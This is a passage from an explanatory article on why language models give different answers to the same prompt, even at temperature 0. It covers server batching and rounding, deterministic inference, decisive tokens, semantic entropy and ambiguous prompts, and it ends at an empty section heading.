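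The instability also affects benchmark scores. On college mathematics, GPT-4o scores 88% if a question counts as correct when any of the ten runs got it right, but 44% if all ten have to be right. The scores of individual runs varied much less, but still differed by 5 to 15 percentage points on some tasks.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) also found that longer outputs were less stable, in tests with Qwen models. When the same prompt was run again, at most 1.5% of items changed between right and wrong on short classification tasks, compared with nearly 10% on grade-school maths problems, where the model writes out a solution. A longer answer has more tokens that could change between runs.

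Lee (2026), in *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, tested much longer texts from newer models. He had each model write exercise plans for six people, some patients and some healthy adults, twenty times per person at temperature 0. GPT-4.1, which gave consistent answers when sorting release notes, wrote 120 different plans in 120 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 33. Yet GPT-4.1's plans were the most similar to one another in meaning, scoring 0.955 out of 1 on an automatic measure. The counts of different texts may be too high, because Lee first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 extract the prescription from each output, and that step can introduce differences.

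Atil and colleagues could not see how the companies ran their models, but they ran Llama-3-8B on their own hardware without the usual techniques for speeding up a busy server. Its outputs were deterministic, which suggested that the variation came from the way servers run models, not from the models themselves.

### How rounding and batching change a greedy answer

Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so any variation must enter earlier, when the computer calculates the logits. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, and rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,004 again, so the total also rounds to 1,000.

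Real hardware is more precise, but it performs an enormous number of additions for every token. In the September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

Horace He and colleagues multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. Many people think answers differ because the processor's many cores may finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of additions, but He and colleagues argue that this is not the cause in ordinary text generation.

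The order of the additions changes because servers save time by processing requests from many users together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions in whatever way suits the size of the batch. He and colleagues multiplied a row of numbers by a matrix, once by itself and once as the first of 2,048 rows, and got different results for that row. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the service. The server would repeat its calculation exactly if it received the same set of requests, but a user can't control what other users send. Other users' requests affect an answer only through rounding, and their text does not leak into it.

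The server can also divide the work on a single request in different ways. With prefix caching, for example, it stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it when the same beginning appears again. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, so batch size could not vary, and still found that reusing stored work could change the answer. This may be why llama3.1-8b produced more than one text per prompt in Nicholson's study, even though it handled one request at a time.

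These rounding differences are tiny and usually have no effect. In the earlier shop example, the logit of "closed" is 0.69 higher than that of "shut", a gap far larger than normal rounding differences. But if the two logits were 2.8101 and 2.8100, a change in the fourth decimal place could put "shut" ahead, and greedy decoding would then choose it. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also explains that last-digit differences can change the top token when the two best scores are close.

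*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much token probabilities change between runs. The researchers ran exam questions through four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, mixed with other questions in batches of 2 to 16, on several kinds of processor. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably between runs, while those near 0 or 1 hardly moved. The softmax formula accounts for much of this, because a small change δ in one logit changes that token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ when p = 0.5 but only 0.01δ when p = 0.99.

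The shifts were about the same size in all four models. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models' texts vary more than others' because those models have more near-ties between possible next tokens or write longer answers, not because their calculations are noisier.

One changed token can alter all the text after it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) shows this with one prompt to Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. Running the prompt in a batch of eight identical copies changed the greedy answer from token 58 onwards, compared with running it alone. Batches of 32 and 128 gave the same answer as running it alone, so a larger batch does not necessarily mean a larger change.

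### One thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab also gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The answers, each 1,000 tokens long, included 80 different texts.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918, and ended just before his birthplace. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, so this first split changed only the wording.

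Two runs chosen at random from the 1,000 would match less than 8% of the time, because the most common text appeared only 78 times. The unique fraction was only 8%, but with this many runs, a low unique fraction can hide a lot of variation.

He and colleagues solved this by making the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A server might normally split a sum of 1,000 items into four parts of 250, and into a different number of parts when it is busier. They kept the size of the parts constant, so 1,000 items always become three parts of 256 and one of 232. With this and similar changes, all 1,000 answers were identical.

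The fix made the server slower. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the time for 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens rose from 26 seconds to 55 seconds, then fell to 42 seconds after He and colleagues improved one of the routines. Later versions reduced the slowdown in some settings. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, added a deterministic mode based partly on the same routines. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for this mode.

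The slowdown from deterministic output can be much greater for large models spread over several processors. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested models with 30 and 70 billion parameters on four processors. The deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another serving program, took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Those modes use one slow but safe routine for each type of calculation. Detent keeps the faster routines and fixes in advance the few values that would otherwise depend on the batch, which reduces the time per token to between 1.04 and 1.17 times the standard.

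Xin and colleagues also tested a standard SGLang server without a fix. When they changed only the server's load, the model's answer changed on 33 of 1,319 grade-school maths problems (2.5%). This result is more typical of how batching affects final answers than the 80 different texts about Feynman.

A user who needs identical answers may also slow down other users' requests. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch required deterministic output, the whole batch had to use slower routines and the server's throughput fell by 56%. Developers can avoid some of this slowdown by building their own routines from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes batch-invariant routines that add negligible overhead during generation.

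### What temperature controls and what the server controls

Hydari and Iqbal distinguish randomness in sampling tokens from variation in the calculations. Temperature and the seed affect only the sampling, not how the server groups requests or rounds numbers. Anthropic, which makes Claude, warns in its documentation that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

Answers can therefore be identical even at a temperature above 0. If the server's calculations are repeatable, a fixed seed is enough to ensure this, so LMSYS lets SGLang users set a seed for each request. On an ordinary server, a fixed seed only partly prevents differences, because rounding can vary between runs. In the shop example, a draw of 0.74999 falls just below the boundary at 0.75 and selects "shut". If rounding moves the boundary to 0.74998, the same draw selects "empty".

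Repeated runs at a high temperature vary both because of temperature and for other reasons, so measuring the effect of temperature also requires runs at temperature 0. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) makes this comparison for models that answer a question through a series of actions. It ran twenty questions five times each and calculated the average number of different action sequences per question, where 1 means that all five runs took the same steps.

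| Model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

GPT-5's answers varied little, and most of that variation was already present at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro varied only at higher temperatures. Accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points for any model. With only twenty questions, small differences between the columns could be due to chance, as the dip for Llama 3.1 70B at 0.3 suggests. Users cannot make this comparison on the leading commercial models that stopped accepting a temperature setting in 2026.

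A service may accept a temperature setting without fully applying it. At a temperature of 0.7, Gemini 3 Pro at first took identical steps in more than 99% of runs. The researchers found that their cloud service did not fully apply the temperature unless top-p was also below 1. After they set top-p to 0.95, the model averaged 3.2 different sequences of steps in their main experiment.

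## How does one different word become a different meaning?

Two runs of the same prompt can diverge at a single token because of a random draw or a rounding difference. Their contexts then differ, so the model computes different distributions for every later token. Whether the two answers differ in meaning depends mainly on how the first different token constrains the rest of the text.

### A token becomes context

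In the shop example, replacing "closed" with "shut" barely affects what follows, but replacing it with "open" makes the model much more likely to write about paying at the till.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the current British head of state. If a model first writes that the year is 2021, it then names Queen Elizabeth, and if it writes 2024, it names King Charles. Once the year is written, the matching name is nearly certain. The last word of an answer can therefore have a high probability even when the answer depends on an earlier choice that could easily have gone the other way. Bigelow and colleagues also note that a person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" while telling a story is unlikely to change the story to match, but a model might.

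The effect can be larger when a model acts as an agent, using tools as well as writing text. In a customer-support example from Hydari and Iqbal, one run asks the customer a question, another checks the account first, and a third recommends passing the case to a human. Each action adds different information to the context, so the runs soon differ in much more than the model's own words.

### Does every token carry the same risk?

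The tokens in a text can't each have an independent 1% chance of taking it away from its intended meaning, because models regularly write coherent texts of more than 1,000 tokens. At that rate, only 13% of 200-token answers (0.99^200) would keep to their intended meaning, and hardly any 1,000-token answers would.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a minority of tokens carry most of the risk. These include factual claims, logical connectives and changes of topic. Grammar and the surrounding text nearly determine the rest. They replace the single error rate with two:

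P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here n is the number of tokens, k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for all others. If 18 of the 200 tokens are key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the others have no errors, only 17% of answers differ from the intended meaning.

The improvement comes from removing the risk at the other 182 tokens. Concentrating the same total risk in the 18 key tokens, at about 11% each, would not help, because 88% of answers would still go wrong.

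Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that about 9% of tokens are key tokens, but that figure comes from work on which tokens depend on distant context, not which tokens can change the meaning. They have not measured the error rates of key and ordinary tokens together on any task. They also expect the error rate of ordinary tokens to fall as the text grows, but some evidence from whole outputs suggests the opposite. *LongProc* (2025) compared models' accuracy on long procedural tasks with what a constant error rate would predict. Errors generally became more frequent at greater lengths, though the models are now old.

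### Finding the decisive tokens

To find out which tokens matter, researchers stop a text at a given token, have the model write many continuations from there, and compare how they end. Finding positions where several tokens have similar probabilities is not enough, because those tokens may mean the same thing. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's".

Bigelow and colleagues used this method on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They began with one greedy answer per question. At each position in that answer, they swapped in up to ten of the most probable alternatives, each with a probability of at least 5%. They sampled 30 continuations from each alternative and used a second model to extract the final answers. They then used a statistical test to find positions where the mix of final answers changed abruptly.

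One question was about an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, where the greedy answer named Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. After that, nearly every continuation led to the wrong answer. In a maths problem, the outcome shifted at something as minor as an opening bracket.

The table covers 30 questions per task. The second column gives the share of greedy answers with at least one abrupt shift. The third gives the average chance that sampling would complete an answer without picking an alternative that led to very different outcomes.

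| Task | Answers with an abrupt shift | Chance of avoiding every such alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 20% |
| Writing a story with one of two set endings | 7% | 27% |
| Grade-school maths | 27% | 18% |
| Multiple-choice maths | 30% | 33% |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 26% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 43% | 13% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 30% |

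On most tasks, most answers had no abrupt shift. The third column is less reassuring because it also counts tokens that the greedy answer did not use. Each of these tokens may be improbable, but the chance of sampling at least one grows over a whole answer. On the coin-flip questions, for example, the greedy answers never shifted abruptly, but sampling would usually have picked a token that changed the likely result.

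Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for sudden drops in a model's chance of solving a maths problem. Seven small open-weight models each wrote one answer to each of 230 problems, and the researchers sampled 64 continuations from each position they tested. They call a token a cliff if the share of correct continuations falls by more than a threshold of 18 to 24 percentage points, depending on the starting share. They found 709 cliffs, in only 358 of the 1,610 answers. One reason so few answers contained a cliff is that the chance of solving a problem can't fall if it is already zero.

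In one answer, a model had to factor 1,092 into primes (2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13). It wrote a second 7 instead of the 3, and most continuations from there were wrong. To test whether such tokens, called cliffs, cause failures, Ko and colleagues took wrong answers and sampled new continuations from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of the continuations from before the cliff were correct, compared with 23% from after it.

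Of the answers that contained a cliff, 32% still ended correctly. In one answer, the chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and later from 44% to 16% at another. It rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

A lower temperature would avoid only some cliffs. Depending on the model, between 38% and 82% of them were the most probable token, which greedy decoding would also have chosen. In Qwen3-8B, 18% of cliffs came from sampling a less probable token at an uncertain position, compared with 53% in Llama-3.1-8B, so lowering the temperature could help more with Llama than with Qwen.

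Most choices matter much less, even at uncertain positions. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters on maths problems that it solved only some of the time. They chose 500 positions from the most uncertain 5% and, at each one, sampled 128 continuations after every possible next token with a probability of at least 1%. On average, the best and worst of these tokens differed by 7.3 percentage points in how often they led to a correct answer. The gap exceeded 14 points at only about one position in ten. These gaps are probably too large, because estimates from 128 continuations differ by several points through chance.

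By contrast, *Finding the Cracks* (2026) reports that replacing critical tokens improved accuracy far more than replacing random ones. Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions with checkable answers. Much less is known about advice or essays, where the meaning can change without the text becoming wrong.

### Majumdar's bound on drift

Majumdar describes mathematically how earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. His formula compares the text with a reference answer and allows a certain total distance from it, the tolerance η. Drift, r_t, is the distance that the text has already built up at step t. Model error, ε_t, is the chance that the next token puts the text beyond the tolerance. Majumdar shows that

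ε_t ≥ ε*_t + g_t

The first term, ε*_t, is the error the model would make even if the text so far matched the reference. The second, g_t, is the amplification, which is the chance of picking a token that would have been acceptable if the text had matched the reference but is too much given how far it has already drifted.

For example, suppose a biography is acceptable with up to two factual slips. At some step, the model has a 4% chance of choosing a token that adds one slip and a 1% chance of choosing a token that adds three. If the text has no slips yet, only the second token would make it unacceptable, so the error is 1%. If the text already has two slips, either token would make it unacceptable, so the error rises to 5%, of which 4 percentage points are amplification.

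If ε*_t is at least ε at every step, the effect over a text of L tokens is

P(text is acceptable and total amplification ≥ D) ≤ e^−(εL + D)

With ε = 0.01, L = 200 and D = 0, at most 13.5% of texts are acceptable, which is close to the 13% from the simple calculation. The chance that a text is acceptable despite a total amplification of 1 or more is at most 5%.

If the distance measures meaning, paraphrases use up none of the tolerance, so there is no amplification while the text keeps its meaning. Under a strict comparison of wording, a single different token counts as a permanent failure.

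Even without amplification, errors can accumulate through ε, the minimum error rate that the formula requires at every step. But at many positions the chance of leaving the intended meaning is close to zero, so ε must be too, and the limit becomes too weak to be of much use for real texts. Majumdar also assumes that later tokens never bring a text closer to the reference, which rules out the kind of self-correction that Ko and colleagues observed.

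Amplification also varies with how strongly distant parts of a text depend on each other. Majumdar argues that errors in code tend to stay local, while an early error in a poem can affect its rhyme, imagery and tone to the end. A program can check code for errors such as unmatched brackets during generation, which resets the drift, but nobody can fully judge an unfinished poem this way. The mathematical version assumes that amplification grows in proportion to the dependence between tokens. Majumdar's illustration with real texts uses a simpler measure of dependence, calculated over only 32 tokens.

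### The likeliest opening and the likeliest text

Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text, as in the earlier example with "closed" and "shut", and lowering the temperature can make that text less likely. Suppose a model begins an answer with opening A with probability 0.6 or opening B with probability 0.4. A has ten equally likely continuations, so each complete text that starts with A has a probability of 0.06. B has two continuations, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so its complete texts have probabilities of 0.36 and 0.04. The most probable text starts with B and is six times as likely as any that starts with A.

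Greedy decoding nevertheless picks A. Setting T = 0.5 squares the two opening probabilities and rescales them, which raises A from 0.60 to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.69. The last row of the table shows the result if a sampler squared the probabilities of complete texts instead.

| Method | Chance of opening A | Chance of the likeliest text |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at T = 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Sampling at T = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
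| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 |
| Squaring whole-text probabilities | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Karan and Du (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Sampling* that these two kinds of sharpening are different in general. Temperature squares the total probability of all the texts that follow an opening, which gives A a weight of 0.6² = 0.36. Whole-text sharpening squares each text's probability and then adds the squares, so A's ten texts contribute only 10 × 0.06² = 0.036, while B's two contribute 0.36² + 0.04² = 0.131. An opening with many unlikely continuations is therefore more likely to be chosen under a low temperature than under whole-text sharpening.

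Calculating the probability of every possible text is infeasible, so Karan and Du approximate whole-text sharpening. Their method repeatedly rewrites a draft from a random position onward and accepts or rejects each rewrite based on the probabilities of the two versions. They report accuracy on maths problems close to that of models given extra training with rewards. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that current methods, including this one, do not sample accurately from the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computation.

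Even an accurate method would not necessarily give better answers. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks. Changing a method's settings almost always produced more probable texts, but did not reliably make them more accurate. The more probable answers to the same prompt were not consistently the correct ones either.

The most probable text may also not express the most probable meaning. If A's ten continuations are ten wordings of the same statement, that statement has a probability of 0.6, and greedy decoding selects the most probable meaning. If they make ten different claims, greedy decoding still returns the same claim every time, even though sampling at T = 1 would produce it only 6% of the time. Repeating the prompt at temperature zero cannot distinguish these cases, so measuring how much the meaning varies requires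 sampling several answers and comparing what they mean.

### Embedding distance and semantic entropy

Embedding distance is a measure of how far apart two texts are in meaning. A separate model, called an embedding model, turns each text into a long row of numbers, and texts with similar content tend to get similar rows. For two rows a and b, the distance is

1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the rows. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. For example, the rows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a distance of 0.2.

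This works fairly well for long texts about different subjects. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* tested it on 200 pairs of conversation excerpts. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, rated how similar the excerpts in each pair were in meaning, without seeing the distances. Pairs with larger distances tended to get lower ratings. The rank correlations were −0.86 and −0.72, where −1 would be perfect agreement.

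Embedding similarity works less well when one detail decides the answer. "The shop is open on Sundays" and "the shop is closed on Sundays" are about the same subject and share nearly all their words, so their embeddings may be close. This weakness explains the high similarity scores that Hoche and colleagues found for contradictory answers. Nonsense can also distort the measure. In one experiment with interacting models, training for diversity made each run repeat its own meaningless phrases, which increased the distance between runs without producing any new ideas.

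Semantic entropy avoids some of these problems because it measures the spread over groups of answers that imply each other. A language model, or a smaller model built for the purpose, does the grouping. If p(C) is the share of answers in group C, the semantic entropy is

−Σ p(C) × ln p(C)

In the earlier example of five replies about Sunday opening, four mean "closed" and one means "open". The entropy of these meanings is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50. Counting each different text as its own group would give 1.33, mostly because of differences in wording. In the example with openings A and B, if B's two texts differ in meaning, the entropy is 0.80 when A's ten continuations all mean the same thing and 2.18 when they all mean different things.

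Semantic entropy depends on how answers are grouped by meaning, and the grouping can be wrong. For example, Farquhar and colleagues' method separated "1998" from "1 October 1998". The measure also ignores how close two meanings are, so it treats 1998 and 1999 as just as different as 1998 and 1066. With five answers, the entropy cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61, however many meanings the model might produce, so scores from different numbers of samples are not directly comparable. Long answers are harder to group because two biographies, for example, rarely imply each other in full, so Farquhar and colleagues broke biographies into single claims and tested each one with questions. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of zero.

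### Temperature and meaning in conversations between models

The study of interacting models used embedding distance to test whether a higher temperature leads to more varied meaning. Three copies of a model talked to each other for 200 rounds, with no set topic or goal. The researchers ran four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.2 and 2, with three runs per setting. They measured how far each conversation moved in meaning from its first ten rounds and how far apart separate runs were.

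Within conversations, meaning generally shifted most at middle temperatures and less at 0 and 2. The gap between how much the words varied and how much the meaning varied was greatest at temperature 2. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied the number of different words by about 36, but the distance in meaning from the start of the conversation fell from 0.15 to 0.02, and the distance between runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. For GPT-4-mini, the vocabulary grew 21-fold, and the same two distances fell from 0.11 to 0.03 and from 0.27 to 0.04.

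The researchers suggest that a moderate temperature provides some variety while keeping the text coherent enough to develop an idea, but they did not test this explanation. At a temperature of 2, much of the text was gibberish, and the embeddings of different kinds of gibberish may be similar. No temperature produced a statistically significant increase in either distance over the default of 0.9. A conversation in which models keep responding to their own output also differs greatly from a single answer to a user's question.

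The differences between runs followed no single pattern. For Phi-4 and GPT-4-mini, runs at temperature 0 differed more in meaning than runs at some higher temperatures. Greedy decoding made no random choices, but the participants had different names in each run. These names were part of the context, and the models built on the differences as the conversations went on.

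## Do ambiguous prompts make answers scatter?

An ambiguous prompt makes a model's answers vary only if the model gives substantial probability to more than one reading. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "What is the capital of Georgia?" The answer is Tbilisi if the user means the country and Atlanta if the user means the US state. A model might give both readings substantial probability, and sampling would then pick one at random on each run. Or it might put nearly all the probability on the country and answer "Tbilisi" almost every time, whatever the user meant.

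### Two readings of one question

Suppose the model gives "Tbilisi" a probability of 0.7 and "Atlanta" 0.3, and a single token decides between them. At T = 1, two runs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The values in the last column below hold if 70% of the people who ask the question mean the country.

| Setting | Tbilisi | Atlanta | Two runs agree | Answer fits what the user meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
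| T = 2 | 60% | 40% | 52% | 54% |
| T = 1 | 70% | 30% | 58% | 58% |
| T = 0.5 | 84% | 16% | 74% | 64% |
| T = 1, top-p = 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 70% |

With top-p = 0.6, "Tbilisi" alone reaches the threshold, so the sampler drops "Atlanta" and every run gives the same answer. This setting also gives the best chance of a fitting answer, because always choosing the likelier reading is right more often than choosing it 70% of the time. But the 30% of users who meant the state never get their answer, and repeating the question doesn't show them that it has another reading.

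Lowering the temperature can make the less likely reading more common. Suppose answers about the country can open with three different tokens, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, while answers about the state all open with one token at 0.30. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 then raises the share of answers about the state from 30% to 35%, and greedy decoding always produces an answer about the state.

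If the model instead gives "Tbilisi" a probability of 0.99, the settings make little difference. At T = 1, a set of ten runs would include at least one "Atlanta" only about 10% of the time, and even at T = 2, only about 9% of answers would be "Atlanta". The answers look as stable as those to a clear question, even though the question is still ambiguous.

### How much can the prompt settle?

Majumdar separates the ambiguity of a task from the behaviour of any model. Let X be the prompt and Y the right answer. H(Y) is the entropy of the right answer before anyone has seen the prompt, and H(Y | X) is the entropy that remains afterwards. The reliability ceiling is the share of the uncertainty that the prompt removes:

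R* = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Suppose a task has 100 equally likely answers, so H(Y) = ln 100 = 4.61, and every question leaves two possible answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The remaining entropy is 0.61, and the ceiling is (4.61 − 0.61) / 4.61 = 0.87. The probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 describe what users mean, which may differ from what the model predicts.

Majumdar proves that no model's output can carry more information about the right answer than the prompt does. The model turns the prompt into internal numbers and then into text, and each step can lose information about the right answer but can't add any. Sampling is part of the last step, so no temperature or truncation rule can raise this limit. The limit is an amount of information, not an accuracy score. In this example it is 0.87, while the best possible guesser is right 70% of the time.

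He divides the shortfall into two gaps:

1 − R* = δ_r + δ_u

The resolvable gap, δ_r, comes from information that exists but is missing from the prompt. The subjective gap, δ_u, comes from matters with no fixed answer, such as a reader's taste. For the question about Georgia, the whole gap of 0.13 is resolvable, because adding "the country" or "the state" makes clear which Georgia is meant. In Majumdar's classification, arithmetic has neither gap, factual questions and vague programming tasks have only a resolvable gap, and creative writing has a subjective gap that no added context can close.

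Extra context never lowers the ceiling and can raise it by at most δ_r. If knowing the user's location always made one reading 90% likely and the other 10% likely, the remaining entropy would fall to 0.33 and the ceiling would rise to 0.93.

Nobody can calculate R* for most real tasks, since that requires the true probabilities of all the right answers, so Majumdar's evidence is indirect. On most writing benchmarks, the best models' scores have bunched together well below the maximum, while the maths benchmarks with bunched scores are nearly solved. Unreliable grading of writing could produce the same pattern. The ceiling also doesn't predict whether a model will scatter its answers or repeat one of them, so experiments are needed to find out.

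### Ten programs from one vague description

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, ran such an experiment with programming tasks, where a computer can check whether two answers do the same thing. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. The tasks came from MBPP (378 short Python problems), HumanEval (164 problems) and LiveCodeBench (182 recent competition problems), in their original wording and in deliberately vague versions. MBPP had separate ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions.

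For each task, the study sampled up to ten programs at a temperature of 0.8 and ran them on the benchmark's test inputs. If all ten gave the same outputs on every input, the model had settled on one reading, and if they also failed the benchmark's tests, that reading was wrong. One original MBPP task, for example, asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs always returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests expected the largest whole number.

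On the vague MBPP tasks, all ten programs behaved identically in 50% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of vagueness. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini.

| Vague tasks | All ten programs alike | All ten alike and wrong | Alike and wrong on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50% | 23% | 11% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56% | 32% | 11% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57% | 50% | 11% |
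| HumanEval | 76% | 11% | 3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 53% | 32% | 32% |

Across the three models, agreement on a wrong reading rose from 10–16% of the original MBPP tasks to 23–55% of the vague ones. Vagueness made almost no difference on LiveCodeBench, where the problems were already hard and include sample inputs and outputs that make up for some of the missing detail.

"Wrong" here means that a program does not match the benchmark's intended reading of the task. When a description contradicts itself, a program that fails the tests may still follow one of its instructions, so the 50% for contradictory tasks partly depends on which reading the tests happen to use. Even so, ten matching programs would falsely reassure a user who wanted something else.

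Ten matching programs also don't prove that the model has only one reading of the task. If other behaviours had a combined probability of 26%, ten samples would miss them all about 5% of the time. With 25 samples, the share of vague MBPP tasks with a single behaviour fell to between 24% and 62%. Richter and Papadakis calculate that 95% confidence that the remaining readings have a combined probability below 1% would take about 300 samples.

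Extra samples did not often produce the intended reading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 44% of ambiguous MBPP tasks with one attempt. With 25 attempts, it produced at least one correct program for 52% of them, compared with 85% when the descriptions were clear.

### Does ambiguity amplify sampling noise?

The common claim that ambiguity amplifies sampling noise, so that answers to a vague prompt scatter and a higher temperature scatters them further, describes some vague prompts well but fails for half or more of those in the MBPP tests. Richter and Papadakis measured inconsistency as the chance that two of a model's programs would behave differently on a random test input. Vague wording made it 2.79 times as high on average, but that average combines tasks where the programs differed a great deal with the many tasks where they didn't differ at all.

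In the same study, raising GPT-4.1-mini's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 reduced the share of tasks where its answers agreed on a wrong reading, from 15.1% to 10.3% on MBPP and from 38.5% to 30.1% on LiveCodeBench. The figures at 0.8 match those for the original wording, so this test apparently did not use the vague tasks and can't show whether temperature matters more for them.

Studies that did vary the settings on ambiguous prompts mostly found small effects. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) used sentence openings that can continue in two ways. "The guide remembered the museum" could end there, or "the museum" could begin a new clause, as in "The guide remembered the museum was closed". In one of two sets of results, models continued with the new clause in 27% of completions with unrestricted sampling and in 24% with either top-p = 0.9 or a temperature of 0.9.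 The other reading, which was already favoured, became slightly more common, as in the Georgia example.

*FoREST* (2025) tested descriptions of location that can depend on point of view. For example, "to the right of the car" may mean the car's right or the viewer's. Between temperatures of 0 and 1, the share of answers with each reading changed by up to 10%, but the order of preference among the readings mostly stayed the same.

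*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) tested a wider range of temperatures on database questions. Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model from Google, turned ambiguous requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. For example, "Show me employees with managers in the NYC office" could mean that the managers or the employees are in that office. The 200 queries sampled per request covered an average of 38% of the valid readings at T = 1, and coverage peaked at 42% at T = 1.3. Higher temperatures also produced queries that did not run, so the gains in coverage stalled.

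None of these comparisons includes clear prompts at the same temperatures, so they don't isolate the effect of ambiguity. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, come closer by comparing clear and ambiguous requests with one sampling setting. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small model, for SQL queries. Taking ten samples per request instead of one raised the share of valid answers found from 21% to 24% on ambiguous requests and from 56% to 67% on clear ones. The extra samples therefore helped more on clear requests, where the additional successes came from repeated attempts at the same reading.

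For every ambiguous request, the ten samples missed at least one valid reading. If the model had given two readings probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and could write a correct query for each, ten samples at T = 1 would have included both 97% of the time. Saparina and Lapata conclude that the model keeps returning to one reading.

Their settings (temperature 0.7, top-k 20 and top-p 0.8) may account for part of this. If a single token decides between two readings and the software applies temperature first, top-p removes the less likely reading whenever its original probability is below about 27%. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that never considers a second reading from one that gives it a 20% chance.

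*Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (2023) found that top-p sampling often returned the same query every time, and traced this to tokens with probabilities above 0.99. With probabilities that high, a second reading of the prompt would rarely appear even if top-p excluded no tokens, which suggests that the lack of variety can come from the model itself.

Models leave out some readings because they can't compute them, but this explains only some of the omissions. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) asked models for each reading they had left out, this time in clear words, and they could compute 49–66% of them. Even when a model could answer every clear version of a request, it gave all the readings for only 12–28% of the ambiguous versions.

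Beam search can help because it keeps runner-up texts even when they are improbable. *Semantic-aware Decoding for Diverse Text-to-SQL under Schema Ambiguity* (2026) reports that beam search covers more readings than random sampling when a request could refer to more than one part of a database. But in *AMBROSIA* (2024), the benchmark that Saparina and Lapata used for their SQL tests, a 70-billion-parameter model with beam search never produced both readings. Many of the benchmark's ambiguities concern how the parts of a sentence fit together, so the readings may need queries with different structures, while beam search tends to fill its list with small variations on the leading text.

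### Can repeated sampling detect an ambiguous question?

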